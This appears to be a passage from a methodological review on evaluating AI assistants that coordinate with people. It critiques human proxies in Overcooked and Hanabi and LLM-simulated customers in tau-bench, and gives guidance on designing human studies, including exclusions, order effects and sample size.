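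The clone-trained assistant therefore did best with both the proxy and people, but less clearly with people. The result with people also depends on which games are counted. After inspecting the recordings, the researchers removed broken ones and those in which the person mostly watched the assistant or got in its way. They suspected that these people were testing the AI's limits. They report removing 41 games, 15 with the clone-trained assistant, 11 with the self-play assistant and 15 with the population-trained one. The analysis that put the uncooperative games back gained only 26 degrees of freedom, so some of the 41 may have been broken recordings.

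With those games included, the p-value for the advantage over self-play rose from .01 to .06, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The advantage over the population-trained assistant remained significant. The overall F value fell to 4.10, which gives a p-value of about .018, although the paper reports p < .01.

Including these games mainly added noise, since the average scores changed little. But the researchers chose which games to exclude after seeing them, and people may stop cooperating because an assistant frustrates them. Users of a real assistant will also sometimes test its limits. The proxy had little chance to learn such behavior because the researchers had already removed the worst games from its training data.

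After testing the assistants with both the proxy and people, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but they didn't repeat the games with people. The published scores with the proxy and with people therefore come from assistants trained in slightly different ways.

### Why the proxy was a different kind of partner

The proxy and the training partner were likely to make the same mistakes. They used the same learning method, learned from players recruited in the same way, and received the same 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion. Neither received information about its partner's earlier actions, so neither could become more cautious around an assistant that had already blocked it twice. An assistant trained with one clone could ignore such reactions without scoring lower when tested with the other.

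Both clones also followed the rule of acting at random after three steps in the same place. This rule matters most when two players block each other, which is where the self-play agents had so much trouble with people. An assistant could learn to stand still and wait for its partner to move. That would work with the proxy, but a person might be waiting for the assistant to move.

Carroll and colleagues think the clone-trained assistant did worse with people in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens because the clones were poor models of people there, so it learned to expect the wrong behavior. The proxies for those kitchens were also clones and probably had similar faults, so a test with them would miss much of the problem. Choosing a slightly stronger proxy made it less like the training partner, but only in skill.

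Unlike the proxy, real people can also learn during a game. Carroll and colleagues speculate that this narrowed the gap between the assistants, because people could work out what a self-play agent was trying to do and adapt to it, while the clone-trained assistant required less adjustment. Comparing scores early and late in each game could test this. If they are right, the self-play agent's disadvantage should shrink over time with people but not with the proxy.

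If people do adapt in this way, a proxy that can't learn will underrate assistants with strange but consistent habits. It will also miss much of the variety among people, as *ZSC-Eval* points out. Each Overcooked proxy combines the habits of several players into a single policy, so an assistant could do well with that policy and still do badly with, say, the slowest quarter of players.

### How the claim became stronger

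Laidlaw and Dragan tested their assistants only with a proxy. They justified this by writing that Carroll and colleagues had found performance with the proxy "correlated well with real human-AI performance". Carroll and colleagues had made the more cautious claim that the effect was weaker with people than in simulation but followed the same trend, and they didn't report a correlation.

Three types of assistant are too few to establish that a proxy ranks assistants in the same order as tests with people. A proxy that ranked three assistants at random would match the order found with people one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six assistants. Testing in five kitchens helps less than it might seem. The clone-trained assistant was clearly the best with people in three of them, but if the winner in each kitchen were random, any given assistant would win at least three about 21 percent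 of the time.

Even a high correlation can mislead if it combines scores from different kitchens, so the comparison has to be made within each kitchen. Suppose three assistants score 190, 200 and 210 with the proxy in an easy kitchen, and 50, 60 and 70 in a hard one. With people, they score 210, 200 and 190 in the easy kitchen, and 70, 60 and 50 in the hard one. The proxy ranks the assistants in reverse order in both kitchens, yet the correlation across all six pairs of scores is 0.97, because all three assistants score higher in the easy kitchen.

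Carroll and colleagues also had no assistant trained with a Boltzmann model, so their study couldn't show that the proxy would rank Laidlaw and Dragan's assistants correctly, however well it ranked the three in their own study.

Researchers still use the 2019 recordings to build proxies. Zhang and colleagues trained their test proxies on 30 percent of the recordings, or five games per kitchen except Forced Coordination, which had three. The proxy for that kitchen therefore imitates at most six people. Of the six assistants, the same one ranked first with people and with the proxies. This agreement is encouraging, but it would happen by chance one time in six.

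Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise used both proxies and real people. Running both tests is better than using a proxy alone, but the results with people can also show whether the proxy is reliable enough to use again. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test how well rankings with artificial partners predict coordination with people. It describes a planned test with 100 participants, who will each play alone and with four types of agent. A random ranking of the four types would match the ranking from play with people one time in 24.

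### The Hanabi challenge

Proxies can also give many research teams a common test. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for the card game Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They trained the proxies on 147,621 games from the website hanab.live but released only 3,079 games to other researchers, to encourage methods that need little human data.

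The proxies stay on the organizers' server. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. This makes it hard to tune an assistant to the proxies' weaknesses. Teams can also have their assistants predict people's moves in a separate set of unreleased games.

Ordinary clones were too fragile to use as proxies. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, 71 percent of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training the clones with reinforcement learning, while penalizing them for moving away from their original behavior. The training minimizes

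$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{clone} \parallel \text{proxy})$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the proxy learns to score more points, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used values between 0.1 and 0.3. Zero scores in three-player games fell to 0.27 percent.

They checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

- They paired the proxies with the original clones. Median scores were high, so the two still understood each other's hints, although some games failed completely.
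- They measured predictive fit on held-out games. In the two-player game, the proxies' action accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 67 percent for the clones, and their log loss was 0.54 instead of 0.48.
- They compared 50,000 games between proxies with the human games. The proxies gave hints about as often as people, and they knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

These checks show that the extra training didn't destroy the human style of play, but not that the assistants would rank the same with people as with the proxies, because no person played with a proxy or an assistant. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the "ultimate validation" requires direct play with people, and they propose comparing how well people play with the proxies and with each other. That would test whether the proxies are good partners, but people would also have to play with the assistants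 to test the ranking.

The first results for two players included these:

| Assistant | Average score with proxies | Log loss on human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The assistants that used human data learned only from the released games. Log loss measures how well each assistant's policy predicts what people did. The clone had the best log loss but by far the worst score, while the best response to a clone played very differently from people but had the second-best score. An assistant therefore doesn't have to imitate people to work well with a proxy.

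Another assistant, trained with a clone of the full dataset, scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other (22.76). Enough human data might nearly solve the problem, or the assistant may have learned to exploit mistakes that the proxies share because they started as clones trained on the same games.

A more detailed study of Hanabi suggests that a proxy might lack people's conventions for hinting. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each card played should fail if the player relied only on the literal content of the hints. When people fail less often than that, their hints probably carry extra meaning. In one such convention, players hint about one card to get their partner to play another. In the challenge's released two-player games, cards played right after a hint about a different card failed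 40 to 49 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information alone.

Agents trained with off-belief learning never came close to this. The method uses no human data. It first trains an agent to read moves literally, then trains further levels that can interpret more. At the highest level, the corresponding difference was only 10 to 14 points.

If the challenge's proxies lack this convention, the three checks could easily have missed its absence, because such plays make up only about 2 percent of all cards played. Testing with them would then not penalize the leading assistant, which used off-belief learning, for failing to understand hints that human experts expect it to understand.

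### How to validate a proxy

The most direct way to validate a proxy is to test it on assistants whose performance with people is already known. Six or more would be reasonable. They should be trained with different methods, and some should be close in quality, because even a poor proxy can rank an excellent assistant above a useless one. At least one should have trained with a clone, to show whether it gains an advantage when the clone and the proxy make the same mistakes.

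Suppose five assistants get these average scores in one kitchen:

| Assistant trained with | Score with proxy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 100 | 115 |
| A small population | 110 | 119 |
| A large population | 130 | 127 |
| A large population, in many kitchens | 150 | 135 |
| A clone | 160 | 125 |

The proxy orders eight of the ten possible pairs correctly. A random ranking would do at least this well about 12 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence for the proxy. Both errors involve the clone-trained assistant, which comes first with the proxy but third with people. A developer who used this proxy to decide whether human data was worth collecting would get the wrong answer.

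The sizes of the differences matter too. Among the first four assistants, a lead of 10 points with the proxy corresponds to 4 points with people. In general, the evaluator can estimate the number $b$ that best fits

$$J_{\text{people}}(i) - J_{\text{people}}(j) \approx b\,\big[J_{\text{proxy}}(i) - J_{\text{proxy}}(j)\big]$$

for pairs of assistants $i$ and $j$, where $J$ is the average return with each kind of partner. Here $b$ is 0.4 without the clone-trained assistant. That relationship predicts a score of 139 for the clone-trained assistant with people, 14 points more than it got. If clone-trained assistants consistently fall short in this way, they are probably benefiting from mistakes that the proxy shares with their training partners.

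The scores with people are also uncertain. Before attributing a disagreement to the proxy, the evaluator should split the human participants into two groups and check how well the groups' rankings of the assistants agree. The evaluator can't expect the proxy to agree with people much more closely than the two groups agree with each other. Building several proxies, each leaving out a different recorded game, also helps. If leaving out one of five games changes which assistant ranks first, there are too few recordings to choose between the assistants.

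The validation applies only to the kind of people who took part in it. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi games, non-experts did better with the AI as a partner than with a human expert, but experts did not. A developer who wants to serve both groups therefore needs to validate a proxy for each.

The evaluator has to repeat the test as assistants improve. A better assistant puts its partner in new situations, where the proxy may no longer behave like a person. Developers also keep changes that raise the score with the proxy, and some of those changes will only exploit its mistakes. Limiting each team to one run, as the Hanabi challenge does, slows this, but teams can still learn from each other's published results. Each time the leading scores rise noticeably, it makes sense to test the new leader and a few older assistants with people again. If the new leader's advantage is much smaller than $b$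 predicts, the proxy needs new recordings, preferably of people playing with the latest assistants.

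## Testing language-model assistants with simulated users

To simulate a user, developers usually give a language model a goal, and sometimes a persona, and let it talk to the assistant they want to test. A program or another language model then scores the result. Developers don't need recordings of people to build a simulated user, as they do for the clones that stand in for Overcooked players. This saves the expense of collecting recordings, but without them nothing ensures that the simulated user behaves as people do.

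Tau-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the simulated customer is told to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer should exchange only the thermostat. The instructions also describe the customer as detail-oriented.

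The assistant can't see any of this and learns what the customer wants only by talking to them. It can look up and change orders in a database, but it has to follow the shop's policies. At the end, a program counts the conversation as a success only if the database matches the one correct outcome and the assistant's messages contained all the information the customer was supposed to get.

### The same tasks with real people

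The result depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the assistant and ran the 115 shop tasks three times with each of four simulated customers. The assistant succeeded on 67.0 percent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The assistant was the same in every case, so the 9-point spread came entirely from the customer. (Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the benchmark during its training.)

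The researchers then recruited about 340 people to play the customer. Six groups lived in the United States, divided by three age ranges and by whether they were white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Three more groups, all aged 18 to 34, came from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest African American group, which had 22. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks. The researchers chose the 18 by running GPT-4o as both assistant and customer five times on each candidate task, then picking three tasks from each level of success, from zero to five successful runs.

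The simulated success rate on these tasks is therefore 50 percent by construction. With people in the United States, it was 45.2 percent, which looks close. But the average hides large errors in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it managed only 39.0 percent. Seshadri and colleagues summarize these gaps with the expected calibration error,

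$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. It was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers set the levels, because five runs give only a rough estimate. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it fails all five runs about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). People would then do better than the assigned level of zero even if they behaved exactly like the simulated customer. Rerunning the simulated customer on the same tasks and comparing people with the new results would remove this bias. The bias probably doesn't explain the 21-point gap on the moderately hard tasks, since 60 percent is close to the average, but that gap was measured on only three tasks.

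The fit also differed between groups:

| Group | Success rate with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
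| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. Since one group was white and the other Black, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between them. Success did not differ significantly between countries.

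The calibration errors are less certain than the success rates. A group of 40 people provides only about 27 conversations at each level, so the human success rate at each level has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, and Seshadri and colleagues don't report a significance test for the differences in calibration. The main finding doesn't depend on the calibration errors, because a default simulated customer gives one success rate for each task and so can't match two groups whose rates differ by 11 points.

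Telling the model whom to simulate does not reliably reduce its calibration error. In one study, giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city in each country lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, barely changed it for Nigerians, and raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

### How simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a broader comparison. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer on all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers, each based on a different language model. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31:

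| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also give more information at once than people do. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

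If simulated customers give every detail at once more often than real customers do, the test can change which assistant looks better. Suppose assistant A succeeds 75 percent of the time when the customer gives every detail at once and 65 percent when it has to ask for them, while assistant B succeeds 80 and 40 percent of the time. If simulated customers give every detail at once in 95 percent of conversations, B leads by 78 percent to 74.5. But A leads by 70 percent to 60 with real customers who do so half the time.

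Simulated users can express too much doubt or too much certainty. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear, which could lead an assistant to address doubts that a real customer wouldn't have. UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned to play users, expressed certainty in 10.6 percent of its messages, compared with 1.0 percent for people.

People and simulated customers also object differently to an assistant's mistakes. When the assistant opened the wrong airline booking, the person replied "Wrong reservation", and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, made it easier for the assistant to recover by apologizing, asking for help finding the right booking and suggesting something else the assistant could do in the meantime.

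With people, the assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time. With most of the general-purpose simulated customers it succeeded more often, up to 77.8 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the differences in behavior, which is plausible, but they didn't change one behavior at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Realistic behavior and realistic success rates don't always go together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behavior, success rates and ratings into a similarity score out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31, yet its calibration error was about 8 points, no larger than the error between one group of people and another.

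Developers also ask simulated users to rate the assistant. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher. Its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the assistant seemed human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the assistant again. It rated task success slightly lower than people did.

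Tau-bench's automatic score is still flawed when a real person replaces the simulated customer. People playing the customer judged that the assistant had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark's program marked as failures. They judged that it had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33 percent of those the program marked as successes. Some of these judgments must be wrong, because a customer can't see whether the database changed correctly. But the program can also be wrong, because it accepts only one final state per task and some tasks contain errors.

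### Why a helpful assistant makes an easy customer

Developers train language models to give complete, polite and well-organized answers, but customers have little reason to write that way. Typing takes effort, so people tend to say as little as they think will work and add more only when asked. A simulated customer doesn't have to make that effort, and its whole goal is in its prompt at every turn. It is also trained to act on everything in its instructions, so it tends to pass every detail on to the assistant.

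In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o playing a student in math tutoring wrote about 90 words per message and spelled out its reasoning, while real people wrote about 16 words.

If this explanation is right, more capable models won't necessarily be better at playing users. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had a similarity score of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of 61.7. The GPT series was the only model family Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared in which models with greater general ability were reliably more similar to people. They also cite Naous and colleagues (2025), who found that better assistants did not make better simulated users.

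Telling a model to behave less like an assistant can reduce its most visible habits and still make it a worse test. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks, and the model disclosed a little less at the start. But uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a different prompt might work better.

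Another approach is to fine-tune a model to play the user or to sound more human. The four such models in the comparison scored between 46.9 and 67.2. HumanLike-7B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 59.8, about ten points below the original. UserLM-8B ranked third among the 31 models for reacting to problems the way people do, but it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with all four models than with people, probably because the models had trouble following the task instructions. All four are small, and none was trained on the tau-bench conversations, so these results are weak evidence against training on real users' messages in general. A larger model trained on real customer-service conversations could do much better.

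### Evidence that simulated users can work

Detailed profiles of individual people have improved simulated users more than general instructions have. Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, to solve a math problem or write a document, and rate the assistant from 1 to 10. They used GPT-4o to extract a profile of each person from the conversation, including how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. A simulated user with this profile worked through the same task, and GPT-4o rated the assistant.

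Ratings from simulated users and from people were averaged within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and problem difficulty or document type. Without profiles, the rank correlation between the simulated users' ratings and people's ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. With the best profiles, it was 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with 5 to 7 dollars for a real one.

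Some of the remaining disagreement occurs even without the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. In tutoring, replacing the real user with a simulated one lowered the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.77.

However, a developer with a new assistant should expect somewhat worse results than Dou and colleagues report. They took the profiles from the same conversations they used for the comparison, so a profile could reflect how well the original assistant had done. They also used the same data to pick the best of ten versions of the simulated user. The 27 groups mix assistants with levels of difficulty, so some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty, as it does when easy and hard kitchens are combined. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants about equally except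 for two small Phi-3 models, so much of the agreement there may come from distinguishing those two from the rest.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, compared each of 40 people with a simulated "digital twin" of that person. Each person did two shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and their twin repeated them. The twins took about as many turns as the people and usually matched their decision on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect). But only about 2 percent of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart.

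The match on buying may be less impressive than it looks, because if 82 percent of the people bought something, a twin that always bought would also have an F1 score of 0.9. The study covered only one assistant, so it can't show whether twins would rank several assistants correctly. The twins also reported lower satisfaction than people did, while GPT-5.1's ratings in tau-bench were too generous, so a developer can't assume that simulated ratings always err in the same direction.

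### Testing the tests

Several groups have built sets of measures to judge whether a simulated user is good enough. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such measures detect faults in a simulated user. They started from real sessions in which people and assistants made things together, such as web apps, games and designs. For each session, they ran one simulated user based on the real person's profile and another with a deliberate fault, and compared their scores.

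They organized ten faults by three levels at which a simulated user can fail:

- **Agreement in ranking assistants.** The faulty user excuses one assistant's errors, or stays dissatisfied whatever the assistant does because the real person disliked a different one.
- **Population patterns.** It approves broken work, stops too early, or states every requirement in its first two messages.
- **Fidelity to the individual.** It pursues a different goal, forgets fixed requirements, writes in another style, switches language, or debugs the assistant's code for it.

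Some of these faults also appear without prompting. In one session, a person wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. An unmodified simulated user called two assistants' responses "perfect", although one assistant delivered the image files and another delivered only text prompts for generating the images elsewhere.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested three sets of measures, taken from *SimulatorArena*, VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users) and SWE-Together (a benchmark based on software developers' sessions). They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set gave the faulty user a reliably lower score. The sets detected six, five and six of the ten faults, respectively, and all three missed favoritism toward one assistant. Their combined scores also tended to be higher for users told to accept broken work than for unmodified users. With the *SimulatorArena*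 measures, the unmodified user scored higher in only 34 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A user who is pleased with everything stays polite, on topic and consistent with its goal, which is much of what such measures reward.

Their own set has measures at each of the three levels. For the first, a language model labels each of the user's reactions, and acceptances count for an assistant while corrections and rejections count against it. The resulting ranking of assistants is compared with one based on real users' reactions. For the second, one measure is the overlap between what simulated and real users do,

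$$100\sum_a \min\left(p_a^{\text{sim}}, p_a^{\text{real}}\right)$$

where $p_a$ is the share of messages of type $a$. If real users ask for changes in 50 percent of their messages, report bugs in 30 percent and tell the assistant to carry on in 20 percent, while simulated users do so in 30, 20 and 50 percent, the overlap is 70. Other measures compare style, the reaction to errors and how much information comes from the user. For the third level, a language model checks each simulated session against the real one for the goal, the requirements and the person's style and standards.

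This set detected all ten faults, but Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed both the faults and the measures, and organized both around the same three levels. The rule for counting detections also favors sets with more measures. A measure that responds to nothing still passes by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. Their set is roughly equivalent to eight independent measures, which would have an 18 percent chance of a false detection for each fault, compared with 7 percent for VISTA's three measures.

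Their measures were also unreliable for some of the faults they detected. Cutting conversations short improved the population scores, because the unmodified simulated users talked for longer than real people. And when simulated users approved broken work in only half of the sessions, no population measure could distinguish that set of sessions from a clean one better than chance. A fault that affects only some simulated users could therefore easily go unnoticed.

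They then scored six simulated users on 351 real sessions, using nine assistants for the rankings:

| Simulated user | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| *SimulatorArena* method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
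| tau²-bench method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the six led on all three levels. The *SimulatorArena* method was best at ranking assistants, which is independent support for it. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as real users did. The Sonnet 5 version behaved more like real people on the other two levels but ordered only 26 pairs correctly. Nine assistants are too few to be sure of the difference, and the same language model labeled the reactions of real and simulated users, so some of the agreement may come from how it labels. Still, a lifelike simulated user evidently doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

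### Which conclusions need people

Simulated users are good for finding faults in an assistant. If a customer clearly asks to return a lamp and the assistant cancels the whole order, the assistant has made a mistake, whether a person or a simulator wrote the request. A developer can confirm the mistake by reading the conversation, and can run the same test again after every change.

Faults can occur at different rates with simulated users than with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The assistant alone was responsible for 48.9 percent of the simulated failures but 24.5 percent of those with people. Most failures with people began with something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who worked only from simulated failures would spend too little time on helping confused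 customers.

Broad comparisons of assistants are also reasonable when one has a large lead and keeps it with several different simulated users. Changing the model that plays the user shows whether the lead depends on that model's habits. It can't reveal habits that all the models share, such as giving too much information, and a shared habit could still put two closely matched assistants in the wrong order. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing many assistants in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. The smaller set would cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks.

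Measuring an assistant's absolute success rate requires tests with real people from the start. A developer can't measure the gap between simulated and real users' success rates once and subtract it from every later simulated result, because the size of the gap depends on the assistant. In the example with assistants A and B, simulated customers overstated A's success rate by 4.5 points and B's by 18.

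Claims about particular groups of users need to be tested with people from those groups. Tests with the default simulated customer did not reveal that the assistant would fail Black speakers of African American Vernacular English more often than white speakers of Standard American English, and adding a name and a city to the simulated customer made it a worse match for Kenyan users.

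## Testing with real people

An evaluator can find out which human model leads to the best assistant for people by training an assistant with each model, using the same method, and having people work with the assistants. The Minecraft study didn't make this comparison with people. The assistants should match in everything else participants might notice, including how fast they react and what participants are told about them. If there are several training runs per model, the evaluator should spread the resulting assistants across the participants.

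### One assistant or several

Having each person work with several assistants largely cancels out differences in skill between people, which would otherwise make the comparison noisy. It also lets people say which assistant they prefer. However, what they learn from one assistant can affect their results with another, which can't happen if each person works with only one.

People improve with practice, so the order in which they use the assistants can affect the results. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two AI partners, and scores rose significantly from the first three games to the last three. A study comparing two assistants should therefore have half the participants start with each. With more assistants, a balanced Latin square gives a set of orders in which every assistant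 appears equally often in each position.

Balancing the order in which people use two assistants doesn't help if they learn something from one that changes how they work with the other. Suppose assistant A blocks doorways so often that people learn to hang back, and this habit lowers their later scores with assistant B by 10 points. Using B first doesn't affect scores with A. Half the participants use A first, so B's average falls by 5 points. The evaluator can check for this by comparing only the scores from each person's first assistant, although that requires many more participants.

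Evaluators should also write down before the study which sessions they will exclude, such as those in which the connection fails. Carroll and colleagues chose some of their exclusions after inspecting the recordings, and one of their main results depended on those exclusions. Evaluators should also expect to lose some sessions. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran 48 sessions of five trials each, but eight faulty trials left them with 40 sessions to analyze.

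### How many people

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 20 points in return, and people's average returns with an assistant have a standard deviation of 40. The usual aim is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, called the power of the study, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each person works with one assistant, each group needs

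$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 40^2}{20^2} \approx 63$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Two groups need 126 people in total. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take four times as many.

If each person works with both assistants, the relevant spread is that of the difference between a person's two scores. When the scores have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.6, its standard deviation is $40\sqrt{2(1-0.6)}$, or about 35.8, and the study needs

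$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 1280}{400} \approx 26$$

people in total, rounding up. This saving depends on learning from the first assistant not spilling over to the second.

Both calculations cover a single comparison. Comparing every pair of five assistants takes ten comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent risk of a false alarm equally among them raises the requirement from 63 to 107 people per group.

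The calculations are based on the number of people, not games, because games by the same person are not independent. Suppose ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 32, and each person's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 48. If each person plays four games, their average scores have a standard deviation of 40, and each group needs 63 people. With 16 games each, a group needs 46 people. More games can't reduce that number below 41, because they don't reduce the differences between people. An analyst who treated the 736 games by those 46 people as independent would get an error bar about 2.4 times too narrow, and treating time steps as independent would make it even narrower.

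The same problem arises when people work in groups. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people made forecasts in teams of three, but the analysis treated the 77 participants as separate individuals. Teammates discuss the same evidence, so their forecasts are probably alike. If the correlation between teammates were 0.5, the 77 people would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Stratton and colleagues tested people in pairs and accounted for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person and each pair their own baseline.

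### What to measure

Joint return is the natural main measure because the assistant learned to maximize it. As in simulation, an evaluator should also record how much of the work the person did, along with how long the task lasted, what errors each partner made, and how well the person does alone.

People may do better with an AI system than without it, but if the system can do the whole task, the evaluator also has to test it alone to find out whether the person adds anything. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared annotators working alone, annotators working with an AI model, and the model by itself. The annotators did better with the model than alone (p = 0.012), but the model by itself also beat the average annotator.

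Low reported effort is also ambiguous. Some participants in Siu and colleagues' study reported little mental work with one of the AI partners because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

Evaluators can collect people's own judgments with questionnaires such as the scales in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which drew on three studies with 409 participants. Asking people which assistant they would choose to work with again is also useful, because that is closer to the decision they will face later.

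### Good scores with unpopular partners

Siu and colleagues tested two Hanabi partners, SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and Other-Play, which learned by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Participants didn't know which one they had. Their scores with the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. They favored one partner on every question that compared the two directly, except the one about mental workload, out of eight in total. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet rated their preference for SmartBot as strongly as possible.

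The scores could still differ by an amount that matters. For 10 of the 29 people, the two three-game totals were at least 17 points apart, which suggests that the differences had a standard deviation of about 18. With that spread, the study had at least 80 percent power to detect a gap only if it was at least about 3 points per game, which is large when the maximum score is 25.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a sharper conflict in a game where a person and an AI agent catch moving targets for points. They analyzed results from 287 people and five agents. Each person played with two of the agents, rated both and chose one, once with few targets on screen and once with many, in either order.

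The agent called Ignorant planned its own best route without considering which target the person was chasing. When targets were scarce, it produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20 percent of its pairings. An agent called Omit used the same planning but avoided the person's intended targets. Its team score was a close second, and people chose it 65 percent of the time.

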